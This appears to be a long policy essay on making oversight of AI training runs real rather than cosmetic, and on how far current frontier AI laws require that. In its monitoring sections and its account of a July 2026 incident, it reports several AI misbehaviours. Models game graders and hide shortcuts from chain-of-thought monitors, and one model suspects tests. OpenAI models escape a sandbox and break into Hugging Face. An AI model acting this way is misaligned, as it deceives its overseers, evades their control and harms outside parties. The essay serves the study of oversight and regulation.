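- A firm pays a large fine for an unreported fault if it knew about the fault or would have found it by following its own process.
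- The protection does not cover deliberate violations, repeats of the same fault, or faults that the regulator had already discovered.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a similar policy since 1995. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through a systematic audit, report it promptly and correct it, but the agency can still recover the money they saved by breaking the rule.

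An invented example shows why the rule needs a large fine as well as leniency. Suppose a refinery finds a corroded pipe that would cost $2 million to repair. If the refinery says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find the corrosion, order the repair and impose a fine. For simplicity, the example leaves out what a leak would cost the refinery.

If the fine is $1 million whether or not the refinery reports the pipe, reporting costs $3 million and silence costs $0.6 million on average. Waiving the fine for honest reports lowers the cost of reporting to $2 million, still far more than the cost of silence. With the waiver, reporting is cheaper only if the fine for an unreported pipe is above $8 million. If reported pipes still drew the $1 million fine, the fine for unreported ones would have to be above $13 million.

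The refinery also needs a reason to look. Suppose a search costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding such a pipe. Searching and reporting cost $400,000 on average. Not searching is cheaper unless the fine for an unreported pipe is above $18 million. If the regulator fined only refineries that knew about their corroded pipes, the cheapest choice would be not to look. The rule therefore also covers faults that a firm would have found by following its own process.

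Leniency weakens honest firms' reason to prevent faults, because it makes those faults cheaper. Suppose the refinery always searches and reports, and that maintenance costing $250,000 a year would stop the corrosion entirely. The maintenance would save the refinery an average of $300,000 a year with the $1 million fine, but only $200,000 without it. The refinery would therefore have reason to pay for maintenance if it faced the fine, but without the fine it would do better to let the pipes corrode and report the corrosion.

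The rule also depends on good inspectors. If the regulator had only a 2% chance of finding the pipe, the fine for concealing it would have to be above $98 million, even if reporting it brought no fine. Some firms couldn't pay that much. A large fine may also frighten employees. Someone who discovers an old fault might keep quiet rather than reveal that colleagues had missed or hidden it, so the protection has to cover the person who speaks up as well as the firm.

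Finally, a regulator may become too lenient with firms that report their own failures. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA under a voluntary disclosure programme that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them for several more days. Inspections found cracks in six of them. The case became public after FAA inspectors complained to Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. A regulator who waives a fine should therefore check the repair herself, and withdraw the waiver if the firm keeps using the faulty equipment.

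## What separates real from cosmetic oversight inside an AI training run?

A regulator can penalise a developer for neglecting its own safety process only if she can detect the neglect. This is difficult inside a training run, because a company can truthfully say that it monitors its runs even if nobody reads the results.

Suppose a developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning, with a grader scoring its attempts at programming tasks. A monitoring program searches the attempts for cheating and alerts reviewers, who can ask managers to change or stop the run. The developer has a written policy for all of this, but no one could tell from the policy whether any of it works.

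### What earns the model a high score

The developer wants code that works, but the scoring program can check only something simpler, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. Oversight is cosmetic when a committee approves a policy of rewarding the model for "correct and useful code" and nobody compares that policy with the scoring program. In substantive oversight, engineers try to earn a high score without solving the task, and fix the scoring program when they succeed.

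An inspector could expose the difference by having experienced programmers grade last week's 200 highest-scoring attempts without seeing the scores. If 30 of them don't solve the task, the model is learning something that isn't in the policy.

A badly designed reward can produce bad code. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that if models can game the reward, training can also reinforce misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the designers' aims, and that models may carry this behaviour over to other tasks.

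The grader itself needs to be tested. A developer might compare its grader with human experts on 1,000 attempts before the run, find that they agree on 98%, and file the result. That figure may be badly out of date a month into training. If the grader's errors include giving full marks to a trick, training will make the trick more common, and the grader will be wrong much more often.

A cosmetic process relies on the original test of the grader, while a substantive one repeats that test during the run, on recent high-scoring attempts and after every change to the grader. The inspector can check this without much expertise by comparing the grader version in use with the one in the test report. The same kind of comparison would have caught Boeing's outdated MCAS assessment.

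### What the monitor reads

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. While training what was then its most advanced model, OpenAI used another of its models, GPT-4o, to look for cheating on coding tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o checked the work during the run and found cheats and faulty tasks early enough for staff to fix them.

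A cosmetic monitor might cover every run but read only the final answers, or it might search for a list of phrases written two models ago. The developer's dashboard would show 100% coverage in both cases. An inspector should therefore ask how much of the text the monitor reads, and plant examples of cheating to see how many it catches.

Her result will depend heavily on the examples. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one monitor against fabricated cases of harmful behaviour. The monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of the cases, depending on how the testers generated them. A developer that chose its own examples could honestly report either figure.

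### Fifty-four seconds per transcript

Alerts are useful only if somebody has time to read them. Suppose the monitor flags 10,000 transcripts (records of the model's attempts) each week, and the developer has five reviewers who can each spend 30 hours a week reading them. Those 150 hours allow 54 seconds per transcript. If a competent reviewer needs six minutes, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, and the developer would need 34 reviewers.

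A shortage of reviewers may not appear in the company's records. Five people can mark 10,000 transcripts as reviewed in a week, and the weekly report will show no backlog. An inspector can find the problem by dividing the number of transcripts by the number of reviewers, or by checking how long each transcript stayed open on a reviewer's screen.

Reviewers who spent six minutes on each transcript would read 1,500 a week and leave 8,500 unread. After four weeks the backlog would be 34,000, and clearing it would take them almost 23 weeks even if the monitor flagged nothing new. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can review, and recommends limiting what enters the queue.

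One way to do so is to read a random 1,500 transcripts properly and leave the rest. This can work because a fault in the grader usually shows up many times. If 100 of the 10,000 transcripts contain the same trick, a random sample of 1,500 will include about 15 of them and is almost certain to include at least one. Sampling is less reliable for rare tricks. If only ten transcripts contain the trick, there is about a 20% chance that the sample includes none of them.

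Skimming every transcript could still catch more cheating than carefully reading a sample. If careful readers catch 90% of the cheating in the transcripts they read, they find 13.5% of the total by reading a 15% sample. Reviewers who skim all 10,000 transcripts, at 54 seconds each, would find more if they caught over 13.5% of the cheating. But careful reading also lets the developer estimate how much cheating there is and see what skimmers missed. A developer that has never measured either catch rate doesn't know which method is better.

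The developer could instead set the monitor to flag only the 1,500 most suspicious transcripts, but would then need to read a sample of the transcripts it no longer flags. If most alerts come from one faulty task, the easiest remedy is to fix that task.

Even reviewers with enough time may do poorly when real problems are rare. If 50 of the 10,000 alerts are genuine, a reviewer sees 199 false alarms for each real one. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) mentions as a limit on its own results. The paper describes an experiment in which an AI model checked drafts for defects. When the model overrated the quality of the drafts, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through defects that took 135 minutes to deal with later. The experimenter set those times and the checker was an AI,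 so the figures may not apply to human reviewers. But a reviewer with 54 seconds per transcript has even more reason to assume that all is well.

The alerts also have to reach someone who is responsible for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that overseers must have the right information, notice what matters in it, and interpret it correctly. If an alert goes to an inbox that nobody opens, the overseer doesn't have the information. A reviewer may miss an alert buried among 10,000 others, or misinterpret one if they don't understand the scoring program.

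Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. When they applied it to hiring software, they found that each of two official overseers might leave a problem to the other. Five reviewers who share a queue could easily do the same. A policy such as "the safety team reviews alerts" doesn't specify who is responsible for each alert, but an inspector can check by picking an alert at random and asking who had to deal with it.

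### Who can stop the run

Stopping a training run is technically simple, because developers save copies of the model and can restart from an earlier one. The usual obstacle is the delay it causes. When oversight is cosmetic, the head of safety may "recommend a pause" to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date. Gaube and colleagues list willingness to act, along with authority and skill, among the things an overseer needs to intervene.

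*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes drills in which staff practise stopping a system, with a record of how long it took. A drill can show that a reviewer's request to stop reaches the right engineer at three in the morning, but not that managers would accept the request a week before a launch, because they give up almost nothing in a drill.

A real stoppage is better evidence. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents it was testing had taken action against real people, well outside their assigned task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists three changes that AISI promised to make before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while the tests ran, and a reassessment of how it designed them. AISI made the changes and resumed most of its testing around the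 end of September. Because AISI is a public body with no product to launch, its decision is weak evidence of what a company would do under commercial pressure. But a company that had used its power to stop a run should be able to produce the same kinds of evidence, including the date of the pause, the conditions for restarting and the changes that met them.

### What the records should let someone trace

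A cosmetic record shows only how much activity took place, such as 10,000 alerts handled and none outstanding. A useful record lets an outsider trace a single alert to the reviewer's conclusion, the resulting decision about the run and who made it. An inspector could trace ten alerts this way, then trace ten changes to the run back to their causes. If none of the changes began with an alert, the monitoring is probably not influencing the training.

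Some developers publish more than counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring during training, tests of the company's automated monitoring, and important limitations. But a public report can hardly let outsiders trace individual alerts, because that would reveal confidential details of the training. Tracing alerts requires inside access like that of the METR and Redwood Research reviewers at OpenAI.

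### How to tell whether review matters

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves human operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, while they lose the practice they would need to take over. In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green argued that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can create an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer without real power may become the scapegoat when something goes wrong. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a reviewer is in place.

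Reviewers' confidence is poor evidence that their oversight is real. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of AI agents. With an existing display, which listed the agent's steps alongside summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A developer that only timed its reviewers, or asked whether they liked the new display, would have concluded that it was a success.

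*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

Several other measures are harder to satisfy with appearances, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends most of them. Each can mislead in its own way.

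| Measure | A worrying result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that reviewers catch | Reviewers catch few, or fewer each month | Real faults may be harder to spot |
| Reversals of the monitor's verdicts | Reviewers never disagree with a monitor that makes mistakes | They may reverse the wrong verdicts |
| Time spent on each transcript | The median is 40 seconds for six minutes' work | A slow reader can still miss the fault |
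| Runs that managers changed or stopped | No alert has ever led to a change | A well-designed run may need few changes |
| Time to stop a run in a drill | Stopping takes longer than the harm would | Nobody loses anything by stopping |

Suppose the monitor labels each flagged transcript as serious or minor, and a careful recheck shows that 4% of the labels are wrong. Reviewers who read 1,500 transcripts a week should then reverse about 60 labels. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". A week with 60 reversals is less conclusive, because reviewers may have reversed correct labels and missed incorrect ones. Staff may also reverse labels just to raise the count if they learn that the inspector checks it.

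The number of runs changed in response to alerts comes closest to showing whether monitoring affects decisions, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A developer that has never changed a run might have excellent graders or might ignore its alerts. The inspector can learn more by asking for the most disruptive change an alert has caused. If the developer can name only minor changes, the inspector should look at the alerts that would have been more disruptive to act on.

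All these measures need testing in real companies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight research is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. The experiments with agents' displays and hidden defects didn't take place inside a training run, where transcripts may be longer and deadlines tighter.

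### When the monitoring damages its own evidence

Even if a developer's monitor reads the right text and its reviewers have enough time and authority, its method could still fail because the text no longer reveals what the model is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google found that a penalty meant to stop the model from taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to its written reasoning too. The model could therefore earn a better score by writing less about shortcuts, whether or not it took fewer of them.

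Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% is the drop in how often words associated with cheating appeared. Over the same run, features of the model's solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

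If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. By a rough calculation, the model would have left 11 of the first 100 unmentioned and about 46 of the later 126. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have seen talk of cheating dwindle while unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled.

This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. The shortcuts might also have increased without the penalty, since models often get better at exploiting a grader during training. But in a comparable Google run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google now cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

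Suppose a law required developers to "monitor the model's written reasoning for cheating and correct any cheating they find". A developer could comply faithfully by reading every word and penalising every mention of a shortcut. Alerts would fall and the developer's records would show steady improvement, but the law would have encouraged a penalty that taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

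Routine training choices can also make the written reasoning less reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. When researchers turned this setting up, the model's reasoning more often gave an unfaithful account of what it was doing. An engineer who adjusts the setting to stabilise a run may not realise that this also affects the monitor.

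More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can work out without showing their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Written reasoning that looks innocent is therefore less reassuring than it used to be, because a model can do more reasoning without writing it down.

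### When the model suspects a test

Developers also test saved copies of a model in invented situations, for example by giving it a chance to cheat and recording what it does. These tests are informative only if the model behaves much as it would outside them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

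The figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. It may have considered the possibility and dismissed it. But the tester needs to assume that good behaviour in the test will continue outside it, and she can no longer take that for granted.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of episodes when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the tester's episodes, the tester will record misbehaviour in about 1.2% of them. Users will see misbehaviour in 5% of episodes if the model never suspects that they are testing it.

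Her 1,000 episodes would include only 40 in which the model had no suspicion. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its rate of misbehaviour in such episodes could be as high as 7%. Those 40 may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), the company used tools that examine a model's internal workings and found signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need that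 estimate to decide how far to discount a good result.

Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. In the paper's experiments, an earlier Anthropic model often reached that conclusion for invalid reasons. A model that does harm because it wrongly thinks a situation is simulated could make the same mistake outside a test.

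A law should require the developer to estimate how differently the model behaves when it detects signs of a test, and to compare the test results with what reviewers see in ordinary use. If the two don't match, the developer should have to explain why before it relies on the test again. This would be more useful than requiring only "an alignment evaluation before release", under which a pass would count the same every year.

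According to ifeng.com, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the decline in how easily models can be monitored will reverse by itself. Google and OpenAI have also reported that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

### Should the law name a method?

If a rule specifies a method, developers know what to do, and an inspector without much expertise can check that they have done it. A rule requiring developers to read their models' reasoning would also have been sensible when OpenAI tested the idea, because the alternative worked much worse.

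An oversight method can stop working while the rule that requires it stays the same. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how the foundations of AI oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had reported that many of those foundations were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Most legislatures need more than seven months to amend a statute.

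A law could instead require evidence of validity, meaning that a method detects what the developer says it detects. A developer that reads its model's reasoning would have to show what share of known cheating this catches with the current model and training settings. It would also have to compare at least two signs of the same misconduct. Google could detect the problem in its run because it measured shortcuts in the model's solutions as well as in its reasoning. If it had measured only the reasoning, the run would have looked like a success.

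Developers could turn this requirement into a formality as well. They might write easy test cases or repeat an old test until it gave a good result. AISI's range of 0.2% to 23% for a single monitor shows how much a developer could shift the result. Someone outside the company should therefore choose some of the cases, and the developer should have to report all the tests, including those that went badly.

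A more serious difficulty is that good evidence may not exist. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. If the law accepted only proven methods, developers might have no lawful method to use, or might drop an imperfect monitor that was catching some faults. The law could avoid this by keeping a basic duty to monitor and requiring developers to state how much they know about each method's failures. Even a wide estimate, such as that a monitor catches between 40% and 90% of cheating, is more useful to a regulator than a certificate that the monitor exists.

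The evidence also goes out of date, so the tests need to be repeated. Retesting once a year would suit a chemical plant better than a developer that releases several models a year. Full retesting after every adjustment would be impractical, because engineers change settings constantly. A developer could instead run a quick automatic test after each change, and a full one for each new model, each new grader and any change in whether the grader can see the model's reasoning.

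The regulator could then keep its list of accepted methods in guidance, which it can revise more quickly than a statute, and let each method lapse unless somebody provides fresh evidence for it. Developers would be less certain which methods the regulator will accept next year. A busy regulator might also renew every method automatically, so it should have to publish its reasons for each renewal, along with examples of what the method had missed.

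## How far do current laws on frontier AI meet these conditions?

No current law on frontier AI meets all four conditions. The European Union has the strongest inspection powers and the largest fines. Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, a requirement that California considered but dropped. California's law took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that July, when it turned out not to cover an attack by OpenAI's models on another company. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

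Current laws on frontier AI mostly require what leading developers were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and foreign rules through June 2026 and found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. Such a law can still make voluntary promises enforceable and bind developers that never made them, but it may change very little at a developer that was already keeping its promises.

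### Which duties apply before release?

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

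These duties begin well before release, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter adds detail. A signatory writes a safety framework, runs lighter evaluations at points it chooses during development, and completes a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. But the Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so a developer that kept a model for its own staff might have no duties for that model.

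The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers a developer once it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

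Several topics the framework must address concern work inside the company. The developer has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around its overseers. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

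Other duties in SB 53 begin only at release. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 does not require a developer to check what its graders reward, read transcripts or pause a run. The developer's framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes unsupervised or escaping control. A developer could argue that a coding model that tampers with its tests is far from a catastrophic risk, and leave most of its training oversight out of the framework.

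New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to have safety plans, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and base the bill largely on California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

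Illinois followed in 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the act requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and update it every year. They must also issue a report before releasing a new or modified model. The act's yearly audit requirement doesn't depend on a release, so an auditor could examine a developer's internal work in a year when it released nothing.

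### The four conditions compared

| | Links to outcomes | Regulator's access and skill | Independent review | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Can demand documents and test models itself | Outside evaluators for most new models, under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California** | Incidents, mostly after injury, death or catastrophe | Receives summaries and incident reports | The developer describes how it uses outsiders | Up to $1 million per violation |
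| **New York** | Incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No general audit duty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| **Illinois** | Incident reports | Can draw on auditors' findings | Yearly outside audit | Depends on whether the state acts on those findings |

The four regimes are weakest in the outcomes column. All of them collect reports after something has gone wrong, but none requires a developer to measure how many planted faults its oversight catches. The EU comes closest, because it requires developers to evaluate their models and allows the Commission to run its own tests.

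### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the open internet was a service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives this account, based largely on the two companies' statements.

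California officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) without authority, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
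- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. That kind excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that isn't obvious from the statute, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show that the models used deception against OpenAI, and breaking out through a software flaw may not count as deception.

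An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the attack. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns, one of which narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. This removed much of what makes incident reports useful. At the Texas City refinery, the informative events were the leaks and overfilled towers that had hurt nobody. SB 53 mostly collects reports of disasters, and if these are as rare as regulators hope, there will be too few to learn from.

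The EU's Code would probably have done better. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, even if no one is injured.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was saying the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho).

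Without a duty to report, the public relies on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed a model escaping its confines, and KQED points out that the other developers' silence doesn't mean they had no such incidents. A regulator who judged safety by counting disclosures would rank the companies that disclosed nothing as the safest.

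### Why developers write their own rules

SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but it sets no standard that their frameworks have to meet. This approach follows Coglianese and Lazer's case for process mandates. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

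If the law only required developers to publish a framework, they could publish an impressive one and ignore it. SB 53 therefore also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks, and it forbids all frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer can also be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, even if it has said nothing false.

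SB 53 therefore penalises three of the four failures in the refinery example, namely having no plan, lying about the plan and not following it. It does not penalise harm that happens even though the developer followed its plan.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that monitoring software will search 5% of the model's work during each training run for signs of dangerous behaviour.

| What the developer does | Likely result under SB 53 |
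|---|---|
| Never runs the software | It breaks its framework |
| Searches 1% and reports 5% | It breaks its framework and makes a false statement |
| Searches 5%, but nobody reads the alerts | No breach, if the framework promised only a search |
| Reads every alert, then trains the model in a way that teaches it to hide its intentions | No breach |
| Rewrites the framework to promise a search of "an appropriate share" | No breach, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days |

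The law catches the first two failures if somebody discovers them. The third and fourth are the hardest to see from outside, and a developer could commit either while telling the truth.

The last row describes a realistic worry. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds (KQED). The duty to justify changes publicly makes weakening a promise a little more embarrassing, but developers still have the same reason as the refinery manager to promise less.

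SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, lawyers might advise developers to say as little as possible about risks that nobody understands well. The exemption shouldn't protect a developer that never checked whether its statement was true, because a court could find that unreasonable, but much will depend on how courts interpret "reasonable".

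### Who can look inside?

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, if necessary through access to the source code. It can appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer just for refusing access. These powers are much closer to a meat inspector's than any in the American laws, though their usefulness depends on the people who exercise them.

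OES mostly reads what developers send. It must review their incident reports, and it receives summaries of their internal risk assessments. SB 53 does not give it the power to enter a developer's premises or test a model. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so an OES official would be like FAA engineers who received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis.

Outsiders will see even less, because SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public records law. Legislators moved the internal assessments out of public view in the last round of amendments, and OES must limit access even among its own staff. From 2027, OES will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help an attacker. But it also prevents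 outside experts from telling OES that a summary looks shallow.

California's Attorney General can investigate with subpoenas, as he did after the Hugging Face attack. In a dispute now in court, the state alleges that OpenAI answered them with "a smattering" of publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages. Subpoenas are a slow way to learn how a company monitors its training runs, and agencies tend to send them after something has gone wrong.

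New York plans a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can probably draw on the department's experience of examining companies' internal controls, but it will have to find people who understand AI training.

### Who must hire an auditor?

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) described a version that required developers to keep audit reports for five years and included a rule on auditors' integrity. Legislators had removed the audit requirement by the committee hearing on 11 September. The enacted law requires only that developers describe how they use third parties, so a developer could comply by explaining that it seldom uses them.

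California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone who isn't on it from selling or conducting an AI audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls these the first American standards for independent audits of AI. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, however, the laws govern who may audit and how, but don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

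Illinois did impose that obligation, with rules about what auditors may see, what records developers keep and what they publish. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia decided against regulating high-risk systems directly and told a legislative commission to study the matter instead. The commission is to recommend a way of licensing auditors, so a bill may follow in 2027. Connecticut has also passed a law regulating frontier developers, as part of a wider package on chatbots and young users.

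The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, expects AI auditors to behave like accounting firms, which stake their reputation on every audit they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen had approved those accounts for years before its reputation suffered, and some plants in Gujarat valued auditors who had a reputation for leniency. If each Illinois developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the state will need some way to check the auditors' work.

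The audit duty could matter outside Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that California, New York and Illinois may set a de facto national standard, because developers are likely to follow the strictest common rule wherever their customers are. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, so an auditor who finds that a developer isn't following its framework in Illinois will usually have found the same about California. California's Attorney General could then seek a penalty, if the published part of the audit contains enough detail.

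### Whom do the whistleblower rules protect?

Employees can tell a regulator things that summaries leave out. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish or silence a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists.

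The remedies are fairly strong. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, courts can shift the burden of proof to the employer, issue temporary orders quickly and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

Critics object that few people qualify for the whistleblower protections in California's AI law. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors shortly before the final vote. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

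"Illusion" is a little strong, because California already protects ordinary employees who report violations of law to the authorities. An engineer outside the safety team who discovered that her company was breaking its published framework could probably rely on that older rule, since breaking the framework violates SB 53. She would have less protection if she reported a danger that broke no law. If nobody was reading the monitor's alerts and the framework had never promised that anyone would, she would have no violation to report and might not be a covered employee under SB 53.

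Contractors are less protected. The people who compare a model's answers during training often work for outside firms, and they may be the first to notice that their instructions reward the wrong thing. Protecting them would cost little, though it might bring in more complaints about matters other than safety.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. It has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

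### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it (PolicyRisk). Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

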